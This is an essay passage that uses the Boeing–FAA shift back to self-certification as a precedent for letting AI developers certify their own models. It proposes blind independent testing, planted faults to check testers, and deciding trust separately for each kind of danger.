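Boeing is a recent example of a company regaining trust. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Over eight months, the FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and it let Boeing issue the certificates for all aircraft of both types from 20 July 2026. FAA inspectors remained in the factories. The FAA had also been relaxing a limit on MAX production that it imposed after a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024. The limit rose from 38 aircraft a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

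At that rate, Boeing could produce about 300 MAX aircraft for comparison in eight months, all built to designs the FAA had already approved. An AI developer might release three or four major models in the same time, each with a new design. The Boeing example is therefore a reasonable precedent for letting a developer certify routine updates to a model that outsiders have already examined, but a poor one for letting it certify the next generation.

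AI testers could learn more from each case than the FAA did. Boeing and the FAA certified different aircraft, whereas a developer and an outside tester can test identical copies of one model. The outside tester should record its verdict before seeing the developer's, so that neither verdict influences the other. A third party should also plant faults in some of the models, because if 95 models in 100 are safe, two testers who pass every model will always agree but miss the five unsafe ones.

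Even when a developer and an outside tester really agree, they may share blind spots, so the tester would need different methods as well as a different employer. A regulator would also have to decide separately for each danger whether to trust the developer. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but disagreed with how the company described the acceleration of its research. Given that record, a regulator might accept Anthropic's word on catastrophic risk and send its own testers to examine the acceleration. It would have to start again whenever a new model could do something that neither the developer nor the outside tester had tested before.
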